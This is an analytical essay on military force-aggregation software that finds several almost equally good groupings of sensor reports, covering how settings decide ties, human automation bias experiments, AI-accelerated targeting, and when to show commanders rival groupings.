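Machine learning researchers call a set of almost equally good models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe one crime differently. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, defines it as all models whose loss, or error, is at most L* + ε, where L* is the lowest loss and ε is a chosen tolerance. One study that Parikh cites found over 1,000 decision trees within 1 percent of the best performance on a dataset about reoffending. Near-equal groupings fit this definition if the score is treated as the loss and the stated margin as ε. *Rashomon-Seeded Annealing for Robust Bayesian Inference in Factorial Designs* (2026) applies the idea to partitions. Its method sorts combinations of experimental conditions into pools with the same expected result and adds a penalty for each extra pool.

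Parikh distinguishes three causes, which call for different remedies:

- Small or noisy samples leave several models in contention. More data of the same kind reduces this problem.
- Some models remain indistinguishable however much data of that kind arrives. Only new kinds of data or further assumptions can separate them.
- Search methods and modelling choices lead to different models. Better methods can help.

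Vehicle C may need only a few more sightings. But if two identical tanks keep disappearing behind the same wood, more sightings from the same hill may never show which is which, whereas a radio intercept might.

The number of groupings that score almost alike is a poor guide to how much they disagree. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 neural networks for each setting while varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the starting weights often produced fewer near-best networks than changing the order of the data, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. Similarly, a thousand groupings that differ only slightly may matter less to a commander than two that differ greatly.

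### What breaks the tie

Random numbers can decide which grouping appears on the screen. The 2001 program adds a small random amount to each degree of membership at the start and again at every update. At a temperature of 1, that amount can be half the gap between C's memberships in the two groups. If the other five vehicles stay where they are, cooling will still bring C to the better group. But in a real run all the vehicles move at once, and a small chance advantage early on can affect which groups form.

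The search method also affects which groupings an analyst sees. On the syphilis network, Good and colleagues compared simulated annealing with a faster method called Louvain. Both found high-scoring groupings, but the average number of links per node inside groups varied less than half as much among the Louvain results. An analyst who ran only Louvain would see fairly consistent answers and could easily conclude that few other groupings fit the data well.

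Changing a cut-off can reverse a ranking even if the reports stay the same. Suppose C's conflicts with the other five vehicles come entirely from distance. Under the 2001 rule, C is then 364 metres from A and B, 335 metres from D, and 342 metres from E and F. Conflict starts to rise steeply at 300 metres, a value that Cantwell and colleagues list without deriving. If they had chosen 297 metres, grouping I would have come first.

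Thresholds have a similar effect. The threshold for remaining conflict determines the number of groups, and another removes candidate platoons before the program compares whole groupings. If a platoon narrowly fails that second test, the program never compares any grouping that includes it, however well the rest of the grouping fits. Cantwell and colleagues also suggest keeping only a limited number of the best candidates for each vehicle when there are too many to process, and that limit could also remove a competing grouping.

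When a system adds reports one at a time, the order in which they arrive can affect the grouping. If C arrives when only A and B are known, the system groups it with them. A system that never revisits earlier decisions will leave C there after D, E and F arrive, even though grouping II now scores better. The 2001 program avoids this by sorting all the reports together, but its answer still depends on which reports have arrived when it runs.

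### In what sense the choice is arbitrary

A system's choice between two groupings is arbitrary if their scores lie within the stated margin and the designers had no better reason for the setting they chose than for one that would reverse the order. The choice between groupings I and II is arbitrary if the margin is 0.01 and nobody has a reason to prefer 300 metres to 297. Choosing either of them over the other 29 is not arbitrary, because no reasonable change in the settings would bring the scores of those 29 close to theirs.

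A choice between groupings can be arbitrary even if the program shows the same one every time, as it will when its random seed (the number that starts its sequence of random numbers) is fixed. Good and colleagues recommend particular caution with methods that always return one answer, because they hide how many alternatives there are.

Settings also differ in how much thought lies behind them. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, divide developers' choices into intentional (made with an understanding of their effect), conventional (made out of habit or convenience) and arbitrary (such as a random seed). They add that most real choices are a mixture. One example is the 25 metres per second at which speed conflict reaches 1. Cantwell and colleagues had a physical reason to set an upper limit, but not to set it at 25 instead of 26.

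When someone has to pick one grouping, a small lead should count only if it reflects evidence. A grouping with a well-founded probability of 51 percent is a slightly better bet than one with 49 percent. But metaconflict is not a probability, and a lead that disappears when a distance limit moves by three metres gives no usable reason to prefer either grouping. A designer can check for this by varying the settings over the range that seems defensible and seeing whether the order holds.

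### When every good grouping is nearly the same

Many near-ties are harmless. The 35 ways to divide the column of carriers all show two full platoons on the same stretch of road, and the choice among them will matter only if the platoons separate. Arinik and colleagues found that when a network had several best groupings, these formed a single class in 66 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the number of built-in groups. The figure was 98 percent for networks whose best grouping contradicted 5 to 15 percent of the links. Groupings in a single class usually resemble one another, although in some classes they differed considerably.

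Computer scientists have worked out conditions under which the data support only one answer. *Shortest path queries, graph partitioning and covering problems*, a 2018 work on optimisation, gives a standard definition in which a problem is γ-stable if its unique best solution stays the unique best when each weight is multiplied by any factor from 1 to γ. The six-vehicle example is stable only up to a γ of about 1.018, so errors of 2 percent in C's weights can change the answer. If a clear sighting then showed that C is a carrier, raising its conflict with A and B to 0.90, Grouping II would remain the best two-group answer until some weights were wrong by a factor of 22.

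This definition concerns only the best solution, but *Center-based Clustering under Perturbation Stability* (2010) describes a condition that also covers the near-best ones. It requires every grouping whose score is within a factor of 1 + α of the best (lowest) score to be close to the correct grouping. If that holds, an efficient algorithm can find a grouping close to the correct one. In intelligence work, nobody knows the correct grouping, so nobody can check the condition directly.

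Meilă and Zhang (2021), in *Distribution free optimality intervals for clustering*, offer a test that needs only the data and a grouping that someone has already found:

1. Fix the number of groups, K, and record the score of the grouping.
2. Replace the set of all possible groupings with a larger, continuous set that contains them and is easier to search.
3. In that larger set, find the point farthest from the grouping that scores at least as well.
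4. Convert the distance into ε, a share of the items. If ε is no larger than the share of items in the smallest group, every grouping into K groups that scores at least as well differs in at most that share of the items.

The test can also include groupings that score worse by a chosen margin, as a search for near-equal groupings requires. If ε is too large, the result is inconclusive, because a very different grouping may be just as good, or the larger set may contain points that don't correspond to any grouping.

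Meilă and Zhang tried the test on two common clustering scores. Their general theorem also covers a known way of relaxing correlation clustering, so a version for the Swedish score seems possible. For force aggregation, however, the number of groups would have to be known, and a small share of the items can still matter a great deal. Groupings I and II differ in the placement of one vehicle out of six, or 17 percent. The smallest group in grouping II contains a third of the vehicles, so a guarantee with an ε of 20 percent would be valid and would still allow both groupings. *Guarantees for Hierarchical Clustering by the Sublevel Set method* (Meila, 2020) extends the approach to groups within groups, which suits military units better, but does not settle how small ε must be for the guarantee to be meaningful.

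A commander may need a grouping even when several fit the reports almost equally well, because an enemy company has platoons whether or not the reports reveal them, and the commander may have to act before better reports arrive. *Clustering is difficult only when it does not matter* (2012) reports the argument that clustering problems are of practical interest only if they are stable. That makes sense for a scientist who wants to know whether a dataset has natural groups, since a tie may well mean that it has none.

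Some groups can also be stable when others in the same grouping are not. *Clustering under Local Stability* (Balcan, 2017) presents algorithms that find every individually stable group in the best solution. Doubt about a vehicle at one end of the battlefield is therefore no reason to distrust a clearly separate platoon at the other end.

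## How a single answer can mislead

A near-tie can do harm only when the system displays one of the groupings and people or other software act on it. That grouping may be improbable even if it is the best available. Later steps may use it as if it were fact, the next report may overturn it, and people may trust it more than they should.

### The most likely picture may be improbable

Suppose a battlefield has five separate areas, and in each one the system's preferred grouping is right with probability 0.55. If the areas are independent, the whole map is right with probability 0.55⁵, or about 0.05. This is still the most probable complete map, since changing the answer in any area lowers the probability. But it is wrong in at least one area 95 percent of the time, and it is only 2.7 times as likely as the map that reverses the answer in all five areas.

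An officer responsible for one area can work with the 0.55. A brigade commander with a single reserve has to compare all five areas, so an error in any of them can matter. The areas may also not be independent. If one doubtful setting, such as a distance limit, decides all five, the whole map could be right with probability 0.55 and wrong in every area otherwise.

The most likely grouping can also be unlike most of the other likely ones. Wade and Ghahramani (2019), in *Bayesian cluster analysis*, discuss methods that give each grouping a posterior probability, which is its probability given the evidence. The total probability is usually spread over a very large number of groupings, many of which differ in only a few items. A program that draws groupings at random according to their probability often draws no grouping more than once.

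Suppose the most probable grouping has a probability of 0.20 and contains two platoons. Eight others have a probability of 0.10 each, and all of them contain three platoons, though they differ in which vehicles belong to which platoon. A system that shows only the most probable grouping will show two platoons, although the probability that there are three is 0.80.

Picking the most probable grouping makes sense if every wrong grouping is equally bad. Wade and Ghahramani find this assumption unsatisfactory because it treats a grouping with one misplaced item as no better than one with many. They prefer the grouping with the lowest expected loss, where the loss grows the more a grouping differs from the true one.

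A system that ranks groupings by metaconflict can show which one scored best. But its scores aren't probabilities, so its designers can't say whether that grouping has a 5 percent or a 90 percent chance of being right.

### Later steps treat the grouping as fact

A wrong grouping can remove the reason for the search that would expose it. If the system shows only grouping II from the six-vehicle example, nobody will look for a missing carrier, although finding one would point to grouping I.

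In the Swedish demonstrator of 2003, later steps also built on earlier mistakes. In its scenario, an invading battalion of about 60 vehicles advanced along two roads. At first only four Home Guard patrols were watching, and drones joined later. Ahlberg and colleagues used three projection screens. The first showed the incoming reports and the vehicles' true positions. The second showed the program's estimates of vehicles, platoons and companies as standard army symbols on a map, where an operator could switch between levels or click on a symbol for details. The third plotted the number of reports and the estimated number of units over time. The audience could compare the program's map with the vehicles' true positions, which a real staff would not have.

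The program had weights for every type of platoon, but the map showed only the most likely one. This was a particular problem when the drones sent vague reports. Even if the program knew nothing about the vehicles' types, it could infer a platoon type from their number. When some vehicles were out of sight, that number was too low, and the map could show a specific type based on very little evidence. Under the templates of the 2001 program, for example, a platoon of five tanks with one behind a barn would look like a full platoon of four carriers to observers who could make out only "tracked vehicles". Ahlberg and colleagues suggest that the program could examine all the weights before choosing between a specific symbol and a vaguer one.

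Those weights concerned what type of unit a group was, not which vehicles belonged to it. The program chose one grouping before it compared the groups with templates, so clicking on a symbol could not have brought up a rival grouping. Ahlberg and colleagues mention rival groupings only as an idea to try, in which the program would produce several slightly different groupings and match each against the templates.

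The age of the information was also lost between one view and the next. Colours faded as reports got older in the view of reports, but not in the views of vehicles and platoons, even though a vehicle driving at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than eight kilometres in ten minutes. The program derived the nonexistent fourth platoon partly from a vehicle whose unit had already passed by.

In another case, the program found thirteen vehicles where there were fifteen. It had combined several vague sensor reports with one that gave a specific but wrong type, so it assigned that type to one of the thirteen. It then sorted the vehicles into five platoons instead of four.

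The program made its biggest error with the company that left the road, showing two platoons instead of five because it used a fixed limit on the distance between vehicles. This error came from the model rather than from a near-tie between groupings, so a list of the next-best groupings might not have helped. The program would have scored them all under the same wrong assumption.

The demonstrator also used its picture to decide where to send sensors. In the demonstration, the commander wanted to know which of three roads a company of heavy tanks would take. The program worked roughly like this:

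1. Take the estimated positions of the enemy units from the other parts of the system.
2. Simulate a number of routes that the units might follow from there.
3. For each plan for using the sensors, simulate what the sensors would detect and what picture the system would form.
4. Recommend the plan whose pictures score best when compared with the simulated truth.

The program also reported how often the recommended plan had beaten all the others in these simulations. Every simulation started from the same estimated positions, so the figure accounted for uncertainty about where the company would go but not about whether those vehicles were a company.

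When staff officers put the picture together by hand, they know where they had to guess. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) argues that AI moves people from assembling the picture to interpreting it, and that successful systems will have to make uncertainty visible. The monograph opens with an imagined case in which software flags a group of armoured vehicles as spread too widely for a defence and too irregularly for an attack. The soldiers suspect a feint, or a formation protecting something valuable such as air defences. In both cases they assume the vehicles are one group, but two ordinary platoons could look just as irregular if the software had put them together by mistake.

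### One report can redraw the map

Suppose grouping I has a probability of 0.49 and grouping II has 0.51. A new report arrives that is 1.1 times as likely if grouping I is right as if grouping II is. The probability of grouping I rises to 0.51, and the screen now shows C with the tanks instead of the carriers. The evidence has hardly changed, but the screen no longer shows a complete platoon of carriers. Another weak report could bring it back a minute later.

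A commander who sees only the map can't tell this switch from a real change, such as a vehicle driving across to join another unit. The staff might move troops in response to something the enemy never did. After a few such switches, they might stop reacting even to real changes. A plot of the number of units, like the one in the Swedish demonstrator, wouldn't reveal the switch, because both groupings have six vehicles in two groups.

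Strong evidence, on the other hand, can leave the map unchanged. Suppose grouping II starts with a probability of 0.95, and a report arrives that is 15 times as likely if grouping I is right. The probability of grouping II falls to 0.56, which should worry anyone relying on it, but the map still shows grouping II because it remains more probable than grouping I.

Designers can prevent the flicker by keeping the old grouping until another leads by some margin. This makes the map steadier, but for a while it may show a grouping that the system ranks second.

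### Do people trust the screen too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without adequately checking it against other evidence. Experiments on it have produced conflicting results, which seem to depend largely on whether people can check the output.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people relied very heavily on a robot's advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in a row for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its opinion, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, and its opinions were random.

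In a laboratory experiment with 135 people, participants reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of cases when the robot disagreed. In an online experiment with 423 people, they did so in 67.3 percent of cases. Accuracy fell from 72.1 percent before the robot disagreed to 53.8 percent afterward in the laboratory, and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement gave no information about whether they were right.

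These participants were students and members of the public, working from memory on a task that Holbrook and colleagues say does not resemble real military procedures. They had no way to check whether the robot was right.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and the cadet could change the answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to decide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials. The figure was 9.0 percent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had taken the same test three years earlier.

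Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right, which makes the bias look smaller than it was. Counting only trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would follow it. Both figures are still far below what Holbrook and colleagues found.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials, and that the public did so in 45.1 percent. These figures probably overstate distrust, because they count every failure to switch to the AI's correct answer as a rejection. The cadets' figure covers 516 trials, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice combined, so it seems to include cadets who were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

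The cadets did consider the advice's stated reliability. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of trials when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing", and in 4.6 percent when testing was still going on. Officers like these can't make that adjustment if a map shows one grouping and no measure of confidence.

Soldiers may even trust a machine less than a person. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, describes tests with a replica of a real targeting system. The participants were 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in the essay *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if many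 civilians might be harmed. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

That is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer recommends, but weaker evidence about whether they question a map. An officer who has to approve a strike knows that a decision is due, whereas a platoon symbol appears on the map without anyone having to approve it. The officer could therefore refuse a recommended strike while taking for granted the map behind it.

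Rejecting a correct output can be disastrous too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own judgment. If so, the crew trusted the system too little. A list of alternatives might not have helped, since people who reject a correct answer could also pick the wrong one from a list.

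Experts seem somewhat less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in studies where experts did work that matched their real jobs, and these included all four that didn't find it.

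Radiologists are an exception. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. A grouping program could build trust in the same way, by getting the obvious groups right day after day before it has to place a vehicle like C.

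The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Checking a grouping also takes a lot of work, because someone has to re-sort the original reports. CSET adds that users need to watch for their own biases especially in stressful situations, and none of these experiments took place in combat.

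The experiments also differ from the grouping problem in what people knew before the machine gave its answer. The cadets and the drone participants first answered for themselves, and they knew that the aircraft or the people in the image could be friendly or hostile. A commander looking at grouping II has no earlier answer to compare it with and may not know that grouping I exists. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes classic automation bias as giving too much weight to one of several visible options. It uses the term "decision space construction" for cases in which options "never appear at all". Kahn and colleagues say that their experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system didn't alert them. Failing to ask about a grouping that the system never showed is such an error, and even officers as careful as the West Point cadets could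 make it.

### What a hidden alternative can cost

Suppose a commander has to defend two approaches against the six vehicles. If grouping I is right, the enemy is likely to use both approaches, and splitting the defence is best. If grouping II is right, the main threat is on one approach, and concentrating the defence there is best. The commander can also wait for a drone to fly over and show which grouping is right.

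In this example, grouping I has a probability of 0.49 and grouping II has 0.51. These probabilities are made up, not converted from the scores 0.253 and 0.250. The losses are also made up, and a higher loss is worse.

| Action | Loss if I is right | Loss if II is right | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the defence | 1 | 6 | 3.55 |
| Concentrate the defence | 5 | 1 | 2.96 |
| Wait for a drone pass | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |

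The expected loss is the average of the two losses, weighted by their probabilities. For splitting the defence, it is 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 6 = 3.55. The loss from waiting is 2 in either case, 1 for the delay and 1 for the action that turns out to be right.

Waiting is clearly the best choice. But a commander who hears only about grouping I will split the defence, because that seems to bring a loss of 1, while waiting brings a loss of 2. One who hears only about grouping II will concentrate the defence for the same reason. Neither would wait, because waiting is useful only to someone who knows that either grouping could be right.

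The result doesn't depend on the tie being close. If p is the probability of grouping II, the expected loss is 1 + 5p for splitting the defence and 5 − 4p for concentrating it. Waiting has an expected loss of 2, so it is better than both whenever p is between 0.20 and 0.75. The system can therefore be useful without an exact probability, because it would be enough to tell the commander that grouping I is a serious possibility.

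The loss from delay matters more. If the enemy is so close that waiting would cause a loss of more than 2.96, the commander should concentrate the defence at once, which is also what someone who had heard only about grouping II would do.

### When one best guess is enough

Some commanders may object that they have to act, so the system should give them its best guess. That is enough if the same action is best under every rival grouping, because that action then has the lowest expected loss whatever the probabilities are. Suppose the ground allowed the troops to cover both approaches from one position, so that the loss from concentrating was 1 under either grouping. No other action would do better under either one, and the commander would lose nothing by hearing only about grouping II.

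A program rarely knows which decisions people will base on its map. The same map may go to officers who place troops, aim artillery, send out drones and plan supplies. The choice between two groupings can change what one of these officers should do without affecting another. An artillery officer may want to fire at tanks A and B first under either grouping, while the officer in charge of the drones needs to know whether a carrier could be missing.

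Experienced commanders allow for errors in a map, but a single grouping doesn't show them where the errors are likely to be. In the six-vehicle example, only C's place is in doubt, but the screen shows all six vehicles with the same kind of symbol. A commander who judges the map as a whole will either be too sure about C or doubt the other five without good reason.

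## Does lack of time justify showing a single answer?

Cantwell and colleagues called the choice between near-equal groupings more or less arbitrary, then argued that the software has to make some such choice anyway. The argument takes up four sentences of their 2001 paper. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. The task is urgent.
2. The user often has no time to analyse the material in depth.
3. A user who did have the time would probably have little use for automatic force aggregation.
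4. So the system must make some automatic decision about which hypotheses to present.
5. It may present a wrong one, and users have to take that risk.

They were arguing against the idea that a system should make no such decision, and there the argument works, because no officer is going to sift billions of possible groupings by hand. But a system that shows two groupings has also made a selection. The five steps don't establish that the system must select only one, and they give no reason to hide how close the runner-up came. Cantwell and colleagues may not have meant to rule out showing more than one answer, since their own program can tell an operator that a unit is one of two types.

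A commander can accept the risk of error without the system hiding it. A commander who sees a near-tie and acts on one grouping knows the risk and can keep something in reserve.

### Some users have hours

The simulated battle of 2001 lasted 13 minutes, so the commander's task was certainly urgent. Other military work is much slower. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* examines how US commands plan each day's air sorties, a process that has followed a 72-hour timeline for decades.

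Even a fast campaign mixes the two. *The Verification Gap at Machine Speed*, an online editorial that takes its figures from a defence newsletter, reports more than 13,000 targets in the first 37 days of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in late February 2026. About 4,000 of them were dynamic, meaning they came up when aircraft were already on their way. If those figures are right, more than two thirds of the targets were known before take-off, though not necessarily long before.

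The argument's weakest claim is that a user with time would have little use for automation. The 204 reports about blue vehicles form 20,706 pairs, and an analyst with a free week would still want a program to compare them. Sweden's submarine analysts worked on reports that had accumulated over years, and they wanted software too. CSET expects software to make air planning faster and more flexible with fewer people, even though the planners have three days.

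The argument from lack of time assumes that everyone who uses the system is in a hurry. If some users have hours, a system that always shows a single grouping hides the alternatives from people who have time to examine them.

### Computing time and reading time

"No time" can mean that the computer has no time to find a second grouping, or that the commander has no time to look at it. The 2001 program took two to ten seconds for 20 to 100 vehicles, on the computers of the day. With 27 reports coming in per minute, roughly one to five new ones would arrive in that time.

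At the platoon level, finding a runner-up would have taken almost no extra time. The program already compares complete sets of candidate platoons, so it calculates the runner-up's score and then discards it. Finding a second way to sort reports into vehicles would take further runs of the annealing search, because each run produces only one grouping.

People are much slower. An officer who needs ten seconds to read a report would take 59 minutes to read the 356 reports from the battle, more than four times as long as the battle itself. Cantwell and colleagues are right that the user can't study the reports. But once the program has sorted them, the user has far less to read. In the six-vehicle example, the user reads one sentence: C may belong with the two tanks or with the three carriers.

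Lack of time does limit how many rival groupings anyone can consider. In the 1990s, Horvitz and Barry, in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, reviewed experiments in which people worked more slowly the more information they had to consider. In one study, people surrounded by distractions could not reason about more than two concepts at once. These findings are a good reason not to show ten groupings on a screen, but they give little reason to show only one instead of two.

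Horvitz and Barry describe a system that did show alternatives to people in a hurry. Engineers at NASA's Mission Control sometimes had to decide in the middle of an engine burn whether to continue it, stop it or redirect the fuel. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Space Shuttle, and stopping early could force it to ditch in the ocean. From 1993, whenever the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, a program called Vista-II listed the possible faults in order of likelihood, with a graph of their probabilities, and ranked the available actions. Horvitz and Barry say that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they don't report whether decisions improved. The engineers were also specialists watching one machine they knew well, which is easier than watching a battlefield.

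### Systems that answer quickly and keep working

A system can also give a fast answer first and a better one later. Schubert, in *Managing Inconsistent Intelligence*, describes a design with two processes running side by side:

1. A filter simplifies each new report by removing any claim with very little belief mass, for example less than 0.01, and treating that mass as uncommitted.
2. The fast process compares the report with a few typical reports from each existing group, called prototypes. It puts the report where it adds the least conflict, or rejects it if even the best group conflicts too much. The time this takes doesn't depend on how many reports came before.
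3. The slow process regroups a limited selection of the most informative reports, old and new. It does this twice, once with the current number of groups and once with one fewer. The result corrects earlier placements and supplies new prototypes.

Schubert warns that selecting too few reports for the slow process could make the classification wrong, "albeit fast".

A report that fits several groups makes a bad prototype, so the system has to know which reports those are. For each report it calculates a credibility:

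credibility = P_j² / (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_q)

Here P_j is the plausibility that the report belongs to group j, the best of the q groups. The same formula works for the six vehicles. In grouping II, C has a credibility of 0.41, while the other five are all at least 0.88. Schubert uses this number only to choose prototypes, but an operator could also use it to see which vehicle is in doubt, without extra computing time.

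The screen could also work at two speeds, showing the leading grouping at once and adding a rival when the slow process finds one. A commander who has to act within seconds would use the leading grouping, and everyone else would see any rival a little later.

An operator can stop some search methods at any moment and take the best grouping found so far. Svenson's *Extremal optimization for sensor report pre-processing* uses one that repeatedly picks a report that fits badly in its group and moves it at random, even if this makes the score worse. The program stores the best grouping it has found. The search can take in new reports without restarting, though Svenson did not test this. It typically finds a good grouping quickly and then improves it only slowly.

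Svenson tested it on simulated bursts of 100 reports about three enemy objects. To save more time, the program calculated the conflict for only a random sample of the pairs of reports, in some runs about 200 of the 4,950. The groupings were reasonably good but not perfect.

The less time a search has had, the less reason there is to believe that the top grouping it has found so far is the best one. A tight deadline may force a system to show only that grouping, but it also makes it more important to warn the commander that the grouping may not be the best.

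### How fast operations have become

US officials say AI has sped up their operations. In March 2026, DefenseScoop quoted Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that AI tools can turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". Task & Purpose reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, stated in a sworn declaration that the military had used AI to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) gives a figure of roughly 1,000 targets for the first day of the Iran campaign. It also cites a book on Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven system, for a rate of 5,000 targets in a single day. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes a newer tool intended to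 be faster still.

A rate of 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds, and 5,000 a day is one every 17 seconds. A person can spend longer than that on each target, because many people work in parallel. With 20 people on duty around the clock, even 5,000 targets a day would leave nearly six minutes per target.

It is much less clear how long people actually spend checking. One operator of Israel's Lavender system spoke of 20 seconds per target. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes workflows with thousands of outputs in which humans are expected to exercise judgment "in seconds", but gives no measurements. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September that AI had compressed decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She added that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge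 the system (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls the degree of human oversight in the Iran campaign "unclear".

Critics often point to the first day of that campaign, when a US Tomahawk missile hit a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. In *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for RUSI, Burak Oktenli writes that preliminary US findings point to targeting data about nine years out of date, from when the building was part of a military compound. Oktenli argues that the compressed targeting cycle removed the time when someone would have checked the data. A Defense One article (2026) likewise cites the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than humans can validate the steps.

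That may be true, but the strike alone doesn't prove it. The record had been out of date for years, so someone could have corrected it long before the campaign. Oktenli also acknowledges that such errors are older than AI and mentions the 1999 strike on an embassy in Belgrade. The planners had one wrong record, not several groupings that fit almost equally well, so a list of rival groupings would not have corrected the mistake.

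### The case for speed

Delay does harm even when nobody makes a mistake. Vehicles keep moving, so a perfect map of where a company was ten minutes ago may be less useful than a rough map of where it is now. The enemy can also use the time. If a commander is still comparing two groupings when an enemy column reaches a town, it may be too late to act on either.

Cooper wants leaders to decide "faster than the enemy can react". Brigadier General John Cogbill, Central Command's deputy director of operations, goes further. The news site Hvylya quotes him as saying, "Shortening kill chains is universally good." A kill chain is the series of steps from detecting a target to striking it. If an opponent completes those steps first, a commander who took longer in order to use troops well may lose them.

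Delays also add up along the chain of command. If a brigade, a battalion and a company each spend two minutes on the same pair of groupings, the platoon gets its orders six minutes later.

Units also have to act together, which Cantwell and colleagues don't mention. If one company prepares for grouping I and its neighbour prepares for grouping II, the result may be worse than if both prepare for the same wrong one. A single shared picture prevents this mismatch.

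This is a serious argument, and it justifies showing a single answer when a commander has to act immediately and would do the same thing under either grouping. But the need for coordination is a reason to send subordinates one picture after the commander has chosen it, not a reason for the software to choose before the commander has seen the alternatives.

### Where the hurry comes from

Some of the urgency comes from headquarters rather than the enemy, because headquarters chooses the size of the team and how many targets it tries to process in a day. CSET reports that a US Army corps used Maven to do with a team of 20 what had taken a team of 2,000 in 2003. If both teams handled the same number of targets, each person on the smaller team had a hundred times as many to look at. Much of the earlier work was probably routine, so the time for real checking may have shrunk by less than that.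 Even so, a commander may have no time to look at a second grouping because the team is too small.

Acting on the wrong grouping also wastes time. Suppose a reserve force is ten kilometres from each of two roads and drives at 30 kilometres an hour. If it goes to the wrong road and has to come back, it loses 40 minutes. Looking at a rival grouping might take 20 seconds. Counting only time, looking is worthwhile if it prevents such a mistake more than once in 120 occasions.

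Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that an advantage over the enemy depends on deciding better as well as faster, and notes that only speed is easy to measure. This is a good reason to be suspicious when a programme reports its success in targets per day, because nobody has a comparable count of how often an officer decided not to move the reserve after looking at a second grouping.

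Staff can also make some judgements earlier, when they have time. Oktenli contrasts the Iran campaign of 2026 with the bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, for which planners had matched every weapon to its target before take-off. Oktenli concedes that a few fixed sites, watched for years, are an easier problem and that planners can't script most operations. Although staff can't work out in advance how to group tomorrow's sightings, they can decide which differences between groupings would matter, such as a second platoon on the northern road, so that nobody has to think about that during the battle.

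### A rule for designers

Horvitz and Barry worked out how a program can decide whether a piece of information is worth a busy person's time. The program compares the action an expert would choose without the information with the one the expert would choose after seeing it, and judges both by everything it knows. If the action stays the same, the information has no value for that decision. If the action changes, the program subtracts the loss caused by the extra reading time from the improvement.

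For groupings, the system should show the rivals immediately if

G > k × r

G is the expected loss from the action the commander would choose after seeing only the leading grouping, minus the expected loss from the best action for someone who also knows the rival groupings. The commander needs r seconds to take in the rivals, and each second of delay adds a loss of k. *Time-Critical Reasoning* shows how to estimate the loss from a delay by subtracting the expected value of the best action available later from that of the best action now.

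In the earlier example of the two approaches, concentrating the defence had an expected loss of 2.96 and waiting for a drone had 2.00, so G is 0.96. If the rival takes 20 seconds to read, showing it is worthwhile if each second of delay adds less than 0.048 to the expected loss. The example counted the wait for the drone as a loss of 1, so if the drone took ten minutes, each second would add about 0.002, far below that limit. If the enemy were too close for a drone pass, the rival would not change the action, so G would be zero and the system should show one grouping.

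A real system won't know these numbers precisely. For such cases, Horvitz and Barry suggest a cruder version in which the program shows additional information whenever that information could change the best action, and accounts for urgency only roughly. To prepare this before an operation, the staff could list which differences between groupings would change each kind of decision and how long that decision can wait. That would fit the advice in CSET's 2025 report that commanders set the time, place and context for using such software and prepare their forces to adjust its settings as conditions change.

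The calculation of G assumes that the commander makes good use of the rival groupings. Horvitz and Barry also have a version that uses a prediction of what the actual user will do in place of the ideal expert. If a second grouping would confuse people into making worse decisions, G is negative, and the system should leave it out even when there is plenty of time. Designers can learn how often that happens only from experiments with real users.

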